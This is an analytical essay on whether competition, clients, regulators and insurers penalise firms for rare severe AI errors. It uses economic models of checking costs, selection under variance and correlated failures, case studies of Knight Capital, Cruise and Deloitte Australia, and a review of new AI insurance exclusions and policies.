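A firm may bear only part of a loss for several reasons. Limited liability generally protects its owners from losing more than they invested, and a contract may cap what a client can claim. Some victims may never trace the harm to the firm. At the original catch rate, the firm must bear at least 250,000 dollars of each loss for the check to cover its cost. A more accurate check won't necessarily change the firm's decision. If the firm bears 200,000 dollars of each loss, even a perfect check would save it an average of only 20 dollars per task, which is what the check costs.

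Even a firm that bears the whole loss would let some severe errors through. After the first check, the expected loss is still 20 dollars per task. A second check with the same price and catch rate would avert at most 16 dollars of that, which is less than it costs, so the firm would skip it and accept one severe failure in every 50,000 tasks. If reviewers became so inattentive that they caught less than 20% of failures, the first check would also cost more than it saved.

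Checking only the riskiest tasks could change this. If 90% of the failures occur in a tenth of the tasks, and the firm knows which tenth, each check on those tasks prevents an average of 144 dollars in losses to the firm, even when it bears only 200,000 dollars per failure. Gans similarly argues that better information about a firm's own work leads it to invest in targeted fixes. But the firm must know where severe errors are likely to occur, and it may have seen very few of them.

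The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile when a reviewer can choose how long to spend. Let $\kappa$ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, $R$ the time to repair it, and $c$ the cost of missing it, all in minutes. Under Lijo's assumptions, checking stops being worthwhile once the system's error rate falls below

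$$\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. When the system's error rate is higher than that, the best policy is to check just long enough to bring the rate of missed errors down to 0.85%. A better model then saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the model's own error rate falls below the threshold. If the reviewer bears only a fifth of the loss from a missed error, the threshold rises to 4.5%, and more than five times as many errors may get through.

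Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in briefs written by another AI system. The reviewer was given the costs and tended to check either everything or nothing, switching near the point where checking would cost more than it saved. When Lijo gave it an error rate for the writer that was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used only one reviewer model and no people, but it shows how a supplier's understated error rate could lead a cost-conscious firm to check too little.

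Cheaper work can also increase the total number of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

A firm that keeps the 20-dollar check must charge more than a rival that drops it, or accept a lower profit. Its clients will have trouble seeing what they are paying for, because at 1,000 tasks a year the rival would have no severe failure in about nine years out of ten.

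## Does competition reward low variance?

Competition rewards low variance in some markets and high variance in others. A firm whose losses are large but rare can operate for decades before it suffers competitively. A rival that drops the 20-dollar check may therefore gain customers for years, even if dropping it is a mistake in the long run.

Hannan and Freeman begin their case for steady performance with clients, who may value reliability and accountability above efficiency when they face an uncertain future. A client may pay a high price to be sure that a service of some minimum quality will be available when needed. Eastern Air Lines, for example, guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service, which presumably meant flying some planes half empty.

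Reliability requires a stable structure, with much the same roles and routines from day to day, and such a structure is hard to change. Hannan and Freeman therefore conclude that selection in modern societies favors organizations with a good deal of inertia.

AI fits this picture awkwardly. Giving every office the same model doesn't fully standardize a firm's work, because agents often fail to repeat their own successes and the supplier may replace the model every few months. Each replacement changes how the firm works without anyone in the firm having decided to change it.

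Hannan and Freeman assume that selection favors reliable organizations, and they give reasons for thinking so. Levinthal and Posen (2007) reach a similar result without that assumption in *Myopia of Selection*. In their simulation, firms search by trial and error for better ways of working, and selection removes the weaker performers partway through. Selection is less accurate among firms whose results fluctuate, because a bad result at that moment is a poor guide to how well the firm would eventually have done. A group of firms with a lower long-run average can therefore come to dominate the survivors just because its results are steadier.

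So steady firms can win even if no client values steadiness for its own sake. But the fluctuations in that simulation are ordinary ones that occur in most years. Rare severe errors may not occur for years, and until they do, selection for steady results would also favor firms that risk such errors.

### A standard to meet, or a first place to win

Suppose clients drop any firm that falls below a fixed standard, as they might with a payroll service. Let the typical firm's yearly performance follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set the standard at −2. The typical firm falls short in 2.3% of years and has a 79% chance of lasting ten years. A firm with a higher average of 0.3 but a standard deviation of 1.5 falls short in 6.3% of years and has a 52% chance of lasting ten years.

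The result depends on how high the standard is. If clients want at least +2, the typical firm satisfies them in 2.3% of years and the more variable firm in 13%. Low variance helps only if most firms usually meet the standard. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* reports a similar finding in biology. In its simulations of risk-prone and risk-averse strategies, a strict cutoff gave qualitatively different results from reproduction in proportion to success.

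In some markets only the winner gets paid, as in a competition to design a building. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, models this by drawing each organization's performance at random from its own bell curve and letting the best one win. Against a single rival, the organization with the higher average is the favorite, whatever the variances. As the number of rivals grows, the best of them becomes more likely to do exceptionally well, so an organization needs an exceptional result to win. With an unlimited number of rivals, the average no longer matters.

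The table gives the chances of a firm whose average is 0.2 below its rivals' but whose standard deviation is 1.5, compared with 1 for the rivals.

| Number of rivals | Even share | Chance of finishing first | Chance of finishing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| 9 | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| 99 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

With two rivals, the firm's wider spread almost exactly makes up for its lower average. With 99 rivals, the firm wins about four times as often as a typical competitor, but it also comes last about seven times as often. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the firm that comes last.

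Rare severe errors don't bring the same advantage. A firm might match its 99 rivals in ordinary years but have a 1% chance each year of an error that lowers its performance by 20. Its average is again 0.2 below theirs, and its standard deviation is about 2.2, larger than that of the firm in the table. Its chance of finishing first is 0.99%, just under an even share of 1%, because all the additional variance comes from bad results and finishing first takes an unusually good one. March argues more generally that finishing first among many depends on the right-hand tail of the distribution (the very good results), while finishing last depends on the left-hand tail.

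The errors also matter little in a competition for first place, where they lower the firm's chance of winning by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the firm saves enough on checking to perform 0.2 better in ordinary years, its chance of finishing first rises to 1.6%.

AI may also make exceptional results rarer. March suggested in 1991 that computers would often raise the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality, which could lower a firm's chance of coming first. Consistent with this, consultants who used GPT-4 produced shoe ideas that were more alike than those of people who worked without it. A firm that uses the same model as its rivals could do better work on average, seldom have the best idea, and still occasionally make a severe error. The number of firms in that position is unknown.

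March's simple model treats variance as given, but he also considers firms that can choose it. A weaker firm that needs to finish near the top has a reason to gamble, since it is unlikely to get there otherwise. Stronger rivals may then have to gamble too. In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) describe the result as adverse selection, in which the winner may simply have taken the most risk. They give Wall Street analysts' forecasts as an example. In an AI market, a struggling firm might let its agents act with fewer limits than a stronger firm would accept. This would help it win only if the looser limits sometimes led to outstanding work.

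### When gains compound

Many firms reinvest what they earn, so one year's result affects the next. Compare a steady firm that grows 5% every year with a risky firm that grows 8% in an ordinary year but has a 2% yearly chance of losing 90% of its value instead. The risky firm has the higher average growth:

$$0.98 \times 8\% + 0.02 \times (-90\%) = 6.0\%$$

But a firm's size after many years is the product of its yearly results. In a typical century, the risky firm has 98 ordinary years, each of which multiplies its size by 1.08, and two disasters, each of which multiplies it by 0.1. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

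$$1.08^{0.98} \times 0.1^{0.02} - 1 = 3.0\%$$

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that when gains multiply, fluctuations reduce the growth rate an investor will almost surely see over a long period, even if they leave the average unchanged. Fluctuations do not have this effect when gains add up.

The average still matters to someone who looks across many firms. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) contrasts an observer, who can ignore rare events because they barely affect the average, with a decision maker, who experiences the results one after another. If every firm starts at a size of 1, the risky firm's average size after 50 years is very different from its typical size.

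| | Share of risky firms | Size after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady firm | | 11.5 |
| Risky firm with no disaster | 36% | 46.9 |
| Risky firm with one disaster | 37% | 4.3 |
| Risky firm with two or more disasters | 26% | 0.4 or less |
| Average of all risky firms | | 18.8 |

Most risky firms end up smaller than the steady firm, but their average size is more than 1.5 times the steady firm's. The lucky 36% hold about 91% of the risky firms' total assets. If disasters strike independently, an investor with a small stake in each risky firm would get the average result, which would make the investment worthwhile. The managers and employees of one firm can't spread their risk this way.

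It is unclear whether investors would push firms toward the higher long-run growth rate. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that maximizing this rate is best only for investors whose attitude to risk is described by a logarithmic utility function. The case for maximizing it is stronger in biology, where a gene that grows more slowly in the long run loses out.

After ten years, 82% of the risky firms have had no disaster and are about a third larger than the steady firm. Most risky firms stay ahead for 34 years. A risky firm that has one disaster would not catch up with the steady firm until about year 85. Selection by size, profit or market share would therefore favor the risky firm for the whole career of most managers.

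Neither firm even has the information needed to tell which of them is better in the long run. The risky firm would have the higher long-run growth rate if the yearly chance of a disaster were below about 1.2% instead of 2%, or if a disaster destroyed less than 74% of its value. But a firm would need about 150 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance of 2% with 95% confidence, so two sensible managers could disagree about the risk for their whole careers without either being proved wrong.

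In this example, the loss is proportional to the firm's size. A fixed loss would matter less as the firm grew, so the risky firm would do better than the example suggests. But a growing firm may give its AI system more accounts and larger payments to handle, so the loss may grow too. If an error can destroy the firm, any constant yearly chance of such an error means the firm will eventually fail. Its owners may still accept the risk, since limited liability caps what they can lose.

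Reserves also help firms survive, but owners have to give up income to build them. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models an entrepreneur who decides how much of a firm's earnings to pay out. Additional capital earns less and less, so an entrepreneur who maximizes profits pays out everything above a certain level. Since reserves never grow beyond that level, a run of bad results will almost surely exhaust them eventually. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average may survive forever. If new firms behave in sufficiently different ways, practically all long-term survivors will be firms that did not maximize profits.

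Whether cautious firms win in the end depends on how one models the market. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, find that market selection does favor profit-maximizing firms. Capital also changes gradually in Dutta and Radner's model, where the profit-maximizing entrepreneur takes more risk when reserves are high and becomes cautious as they run low. A severe AI error may leave a firm no time to become cautious, since it can wipe out even the firm's highest reserves in a day.

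### Learning from lucky survivors

Firms also copy one another, which may spread a risky practice faster than selection can remove it. Among 100 steady firms and 100 risky firms from the example, the 82 largest after ten years are, on average, all risky. A business writer who looked for what the most successful firms had in common would find that they all took the risk. If the damaged firms were left out of the comparison, the risky practice would seem to produce 8% growth a year, when its true average is 6.0% and its long-run rate is 3.0%.

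Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, calls this problem the undersampling of failure. In an interview with Krakovsky (2004), he recalls a seminar whose speaker described people who had founded several companies as persistent and able to win support for ideas that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly required the same qualities. Firms that take large risks tend to do very well or very badly, and those that do very badly close or change their approach, so few people study them. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) shows that a risky practice can therefore look better than a reliable one among surviving firms, even if it makes no difference to performance across all firms.

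Success stories can strongly influence people's choices. *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* describes an experiment in which people bet on whether founders who had graduated from college or founders who had dropped out were more likely to succeed. Of those who had seen examples of successful graduates, 87% bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those who had seen examples of successful dropouts. A manager who reads mainly about firms that gave their AI agents wide autonomy and prospered is in a similar position.

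Long survival isn't strong evidence of skill. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An observer who met only those hundred leaders might credit them with talent. Alchian adds that greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. Judging a firm's long record therefore requires knowing how many similar firms started out and how large their risks were.

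More selection can even lower the proportion of skilled firms. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulate 50 firms, each with an even chance of being skilled. A firm's performance is its skill plus an amount of luck that never changes, and in each period new firms replace the worst 10%. If luck follows a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck has a very long tail, the proportion rises at first and then falls back to nearly half. In that case, the firms that survive longest need so much luck that skill makes little difference, so firms that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20.

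Pop music is a possible real example. According to Liu and Tsay, an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart found that those with a top-20 hit typically reached only 40th to 45th place with their next single. Acts that had reached 22nd to 30th place had the best prospects, presumably because their success owed less to luck.

The result of Denrell and colleagues does not transfer directly to severe AI errors, because it depends on lasting luck. When they redraw each firm's luck every period, selection favors the better firms. A careless firm likewise faces a new risk of a severe error each year, so each year without one is slightly more evidence that a firm is careful. But luck can also last, because a firm that wins large clients before its first error may keep them for a long time.

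When the risk is independent from year to year, selection works slowly. Suppose half the firms are steady and half are risky, with the growth rates used above. Steady firms make up 55% of the firms that have never had a disaster after ten years, and 73% after 50. But the risky firms together hold about 52% of the market after ten years and 62% after 50, because a few of them have become very large. Whether competition has favored caution therefore depends on whether one measures by number of firms or by market share.

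A firm's own experience can mislead it in a similar way. Managers who have coped with small errors for years might easily conclude that they can cope with any error. A firm could learn more by investigating its near misses, but only if it recognizes them. An error that a backup happened to reverse may look like another small mistake.

### When every firm makes the same error

Competition can favor some firms over others only if they differ. If all the firms in a market use the same AI system and it fails at all of them at once, each loses a similar amount, their ranking stays the same, and clients have no better firm to switch to. Competition may still favor firms that recover faster or kept larger reserves, but it can't reward avoiding the system, because no firm did. Clients could punish the whole industry by going without its services, but few can do without payroll or legal advice.

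Shared losses also slow the growth of a group more than independent losses with the same average. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, work this out for genes. Bad luck in finding food strikes the carriers of a gene separately, while a storm may kill many of them together. If a shared disaster kills a fraction $p$ of the carriers, it reduces the gene's long-run growth as much as independent deaths would if they were

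$$\alpha = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{p}$$

times as frequent. The factor is about 1.5 when the disaster kills 60% of the carriers and 2.6 when it kills 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to a group of firms that share a way of working. If each firm independently has a 2% yearly chance of closing, closures reduce the group's growth by about 2 percentage points a year. If the firms all depend on one AI system that fails about once in 45 years and closes 90% of them, each firm's yearly risk is still 2%, but the group's growth falls by about 5.1 points. Kim and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answers, so this worry is more than theoretical, although shared mistakes on test questions are very different from simultaneous bankruptcies.

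McNamara and colleagues also calculate how a group should divide itself between a shared risk and a separate one. They compare traveling together by plane, where a crash kills everyone on board, with driving separately. If the chance of a plane crash is $\lambda$ and the chance that a driver dies is $\mu$, the group grows fastest in the long run when the share that flies is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

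Suppose a shared AI system has a 1% chance each year of destroying every firm that uses it, while each firm without it has a separate 2% chance of failing. The group would do best if only half its firms used the system, even though using it halves each firm's risk. But no firm has a reason to join the half with the higher risk. The three biologists observe that travelers who aren't with close relatives should likewise choose the safer option. When every firm does this, the whole group depends on one system.

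Selection can act suddenly if some firms hold out against adopting a risky AI system. Suppose steady and risky firms start with equal shares of a market, and all the risky firms use the same system. After 20 years without a disaster, the steady firms' share has fallen to 36%. If the system then fails everywhere and every risky firm loses 90% of its value, the steady firms have 85% of what remains. But they had to spend those 20 years growing more slowly than their rivals while investors and business writers praised the other approach, and any that gave in and adopted the system in year 19 lose as much as the other risky firms.

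## Do clients, regulators and insurers punish firms for rare severe errors?

Clients, regulators and insurers punish some firms for rare severe errors, but usually only after the damage is done. The penalty depends heavily on how the firm behaves afterward and on who bears the loss. Insurers could in principle charge a firm for its risk before anything goes wrong, but so far many American liability insurers have responded to AI by obtaining the right to refuse claims that involve it.

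### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares, came close to bankruptcy in 2012 after an automated system went wrong. The system sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges and used no modern AI. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the trouble began with one missed step in a software update. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American securities markets.)

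A Knight Capital technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that turned this function on. The function was meant to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop and did not retest the function. When 212 small orders reached the eighth server on 1 August 2012, the server kept sending orders to the market. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it ultimately lost more than $460 million.

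Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it, and the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion.

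The losses pushed Knight "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013. Three months later, the SEC fined Knight less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight suffered so quickly because it owned the unwanted shares and bore the losses on them. A firm whose AI system gives a client bad advice may lose nothing until the client notices.

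### A crash, an omission and a costly business

The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, is harder to interpret. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise described its car's collision with her as unavoidable. The car stopped but then moved off again with her trapped underneath, according to Luu's notes on the later investigation. It dragged her about 20 feet, and she suffered serious injuries. The car's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact.

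Cruise did not fully disclose to regulators or the press that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that California's motor vehicle and utilities regulators later suspended Cruise's permits and that Cruise paused its ride service. The federal road safety regulator and the California utilities commission were already investigating when the Justice Department and the SEC opened their own investigations (Smart Cities Dive).

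Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had not meant to mislead regulators. It blamed the omission on technical difficulties, bad decisions and poor leadership. It also criticized executives' adversarial approach to regulators, and GM hoped that admitting these failings would help return the cars to the road, according to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*.

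The finding about intent deserves some caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Cruise later paid a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxi business and move Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance features for GM's own cars. The decision surprised Mathews (2024) because GM's executives had said for more than a year that they were committed to Cruise and that its taxis would soon return. The announcement, General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), cites the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, but does not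 mention the crash. Rivard (2024), in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*, reports that GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year and that more than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016.

The crash alone probably did not end Cruise's business. Waymo's cars have been in a few serious crashes, and the company has kept expanding. Cruise's concealment made things worse, since the fine was for lying and GM blamed the company's leadership. But the fine was tiny compared with the cost of funding an idle taxi company. A year off the road cost about 2,000 times as much as the fine, if Cruise was spending at the rate GM later expected to save.

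GM's stated reasons are believable, because it kept paying for a year after the crash and the business needed a great deal more capital. But they aren't independent of the crash, because Cruise's rivals could expand while its own taxis were off the road. Part of the "increasingly competitive" market that GM cited may therefore have been a consequence of the suspension. GM also had an obvious reason not to mention the crash in a press release. Most likely, Cruise lost a year it could not spare because of the crash and the concealment, and GM then lost patience. Nobody can say whether GM would have continued if Cruise had told regulators everything on the first day.

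### Deloitte keeps most of its fee

Deloitte Australia faced much lighter consequences. It wrote a 237-page report for the Australian employment department on a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A researcher spotted the errors (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI system.

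Deloitte refunded just over 97,000 Australian dollars of a contract worth about 440,000, according to CFO Dive, so it kept about 78% of the fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations still stood. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) called the report's methodology "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert."

It is not publicly known whether Deloitte lost work over this. The firm had won contracts worth almost $25 million from the same department since 2021, and the department declined to say whether it would hire Deloitte again. Losing that client would have cost Deloitte far more than the refund did. The Australian government publishes its contracts, so someone could compare Deloitte's later awards with those of its main rivals. A month after the Australian refund, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte report for a Canadian government also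 contained fabricated research. No refund had been reported in that case at the time.

| | Knight Capital | Cruise | Deloitte Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Millions of unwanted trades | Dragged an injured pedestrian | Invented references |
| Fine or refund, in US dollars | 12 million | 500,000 | about 63,000 |
| Larger cost | Over 460 million in trading losses | More than a year without a ride service | None known |
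| Outcome | Parent company merged within a year | Owner ended taxi funding after 14 months | Carried on |

These cases don't show how much a given error harms a firm, because the errors were so different. Deloitte's mistake injured nobody, and its client kept the recommendations. The firms differed too. Deloitte is part of a very large business with many other clients, while Cruise had one main owner and needed permits to operate. All three cases are also famous, and firms attract less attention when they recover quietly from a severe error, or when they are small and close because of one.

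### How investors and customers react

Studies of share prices cover more cases. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then measure how far they depart from that pattern around the day of some event. If $R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$ and $M_t$ is the market's, the abnormal return is

$$AR_t = R_t - (a + b M_t)$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from an earlier period. Suppose a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market and $a$ is zero. If the share falls 6% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −3%.

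*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger effect, an average abnormal loss of 21.04% at five American financial firms. But five firms are too few for a reliable average, since it would also be 21% if one firm had lost 85% and the other four 5% each.

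*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined cyberattacks from 2012 to 2022 and, unlike earlier studies, found no statistically significant effect on share prices across the market. Its result differed because it corrected for the wider swings in share prices around big news and for the tendency of different companies' returns to move together. Without these corrections, a test can make ordinary noise look like a penalty. The same corrections might weaken some of the results for AI failures.

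Event studies also miss unlisted companies and unreported failures. A fall in the share price partly reflects what investors expect fines and lost customers to cost, so it isn't a separate punishment on top of them.

Customers may be more forgiving when a machine makes the mistake. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers judged a brand less harshly for an algorithm's error than for a person's. People see an algorithm as having less of a mind, so they hold it less responsible. If customers do react this way, a firm that replaced an employee with a program that made the same mistakes would lose less goodwill over them.

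That advantage may not extend to today's AI systems. Consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed humanlike, used machine learning, or did subjective or interactive work, and a customer service chatbot fits all of these. The study also predates ChatGPT and was about consumers. A company that hires professional advisers may care less about whether a person or an AI made the mistake than about why nobody checked the work.

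### Do firms that adopt AI survive?

The most direct evidence would come from following firms after they adopt AI and counting how many grow, shrink or close. There seem to be no such published figures for 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence concerns investors' expectations. For example, Kurter and Bhatti's *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* analyzes how shares responded to 138 announcements of AI investments by large British companies between 2019 and 2023. These reactions can't show what happened to the firms years later.

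The effect of rare severe errors would be hard to detect even with good data on firm survival. Suppose 8% of firms that don't use AI close each year, and 8.1% of firms that do, because AI errors close one more firm in every thousand. After two years, about 154 of every 1,000 firms without AI would have closed, compared with about 155 with it. A researcher would need around 600,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

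The groups would also have to be alike in other ways. Healthy firms may find it easier to pay for new technology, which would make AI look safer than it is, while struggling firms may adopt it to cut costs, which would make it look riskier than it is.

### How insurance could charge for a risk in advance

An insurer collects a premium every year, so it can charge a firm for the risk of a severe error even if the error never happens. A fine or an angry client can punish the firm only after an error.

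The 20-dollar check described earlier shows how this might work. Severe errors cost an average of 100 dollars per task without the check and 20 dollars with it. Suppose every firm has to insure the whole loss, half the firms perform the check, and premiums just cover expected claims. The table gives each firm's combined cost of insurance and checking.

| Cost per task, in dollars | Insurer can verify the check | Insurer can't verify it |
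|---|---|---|
| Firm that checks | 40 | 80 |
| Firm that doesn't | 100 | 60 |

If the insurer can see which firms check, checking saves a firm 60 dollars per task. If it can't, it has to charge every firm the average premium of 60 dollars, and a firm that checks spends 20 dollars more than rivals that don't. Firms then have a reason to stop checking, and as they do, the premium rises toward 100 dollars. Every firm ends up paying more than twice what it would have paid if the insurer could have verified the check.

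The example also assumes that firms have to insure the whole loss. A firm that would bear only a fifth of the loss expects severe errors to cost it 20 dollars per task without any check or insurance, so it wouldn't choose to pay 40. Clients can change this by insisting on coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove that they have the relevant insurance. (CSIS is a research institute in Washington.)

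Insurers know little about how their customers use AI. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, judged in 2025 that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable. Two of the problems are this lack of information and the size of the largest possible loss. The losses CSIS cites range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. That range overstates the uncertainty about any one kind of error, because the copyright dispute was not about a mistake in an AI system's answers.

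### Exclusions from January 2026

Until recently, most American business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they generally covered losses that it caused. Insurers call this "silent AI." *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers are now ending this coverage, much as they once began to exclude cyberattacks from ordinary policies.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, made three generative-AI exclusions available for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes coverage only for advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work.

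An AI exclusion can apply even when the claim has only a slight connection to AI. A building contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job could lose coverage for a claim to which that estimate contributed, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for professional errors and claims against directors. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Berkley's exclusion matters more to a consulting firm than ISO's, which is for general liability policies, because those policies mainly cover injury and damage rather than bad advice.

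CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records for such exclusions by the end of July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025. But a filing in one state may apply to many policies or to none, so these figures don't establish the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The insurer AIG filed for an exclusion while telling regulators that it had "no plans to implement" it yet (Tom's Hardware). In July, a vice president at ISO's parent company who had helped write the exclusion forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

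Insurers say they fear many simultaneous claims more than one large one. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. Insuring many firms together doesn't average out such losses, as the first section showed.

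An AI exclusion can remove the same coverage from a firm that checks everything as from one that checks nothing, so it doesn't price each firm's risk. It does make both firms bear more of their own losses, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful if they know about the exclusion and have enough money to lose. Many firms may not know about it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, warns that firms are losing AI coverage without realizing it.

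A firm also cannot expect its AI supplier to cover the loss. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit the company's liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. Under such terms, a firm that pays 20,000 dollars a year and loses a million dollars to an error could recover at most 2% of its loss.

### New policies for AI errors

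Some insurers offer to cover AI risks explicitly, at least in part. The German reinsurer Munich Re agrees with a customer on a target accuracy or error rate for an AI system and pays if the system misses the target. Armilla covers inaccurate and invented output up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven of its product lines.

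Testudo launched an insurance policy in January 2026 for firms that use other companies' AI systems. It covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in AI output, as well as injury, property damage, defamation and some data leaks, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo promised not to require invasive audits, which makes the policy easier to buy but may make it harder for the insurer to tell careful firms from careless ones.

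Nobody has published good figures on how many firms have bought policies like these, though Kenneally says that most companies haven't. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they wanted coverage for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. It is unclear whether 10% would be enough, because neither buyers nor insurers know how likely extreme losses are or how large they could be.

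### Which lucky firms pay anything?

The SEC required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders and made each chief executive certify them annually. Such rules apply whether or not a firm has had an accident, but the SEC charged Knight only after the firm had lost $460 million. It found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011, 13 months before the loss. A regulator that wanted to catch such firms earlier would have to inspect many that had never had a serious accident.

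Investors react faster than regulators, often within days, but mainly to the firm that had the accident. In the study of five financial firms, the rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days, less than a hundredth of the average loss at those five. That small loss suggests that investors did not greatly change their view of similar firms, although some of those firms may have had safer systems.

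Clients are even slower to punish errors when they can't judge the work themselves. The Australian department published Deloitte's report before a researcher noticed the invented references. If nobody had checked them, Deloitte would have kept its whole fee and its reputation for careful work.

That leaves insurers best placed to charge lucky firms, if they can find out how those firms work. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask about a customer's AI governance as a condition of coverage. But insurers also compete with one another. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects that strict exclusions will make some policies harder to sell, and that some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead.

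Competition could also weaken the conditions that insurers attach to coverage. CSIS cites a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of demanding better security. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, yet by their account it did little to make customers safer. An AI insurer that insists on the 20-dollar check may likewise lose business to one that doesn't require it, at least until the second insurer has a year of very heavy losses.
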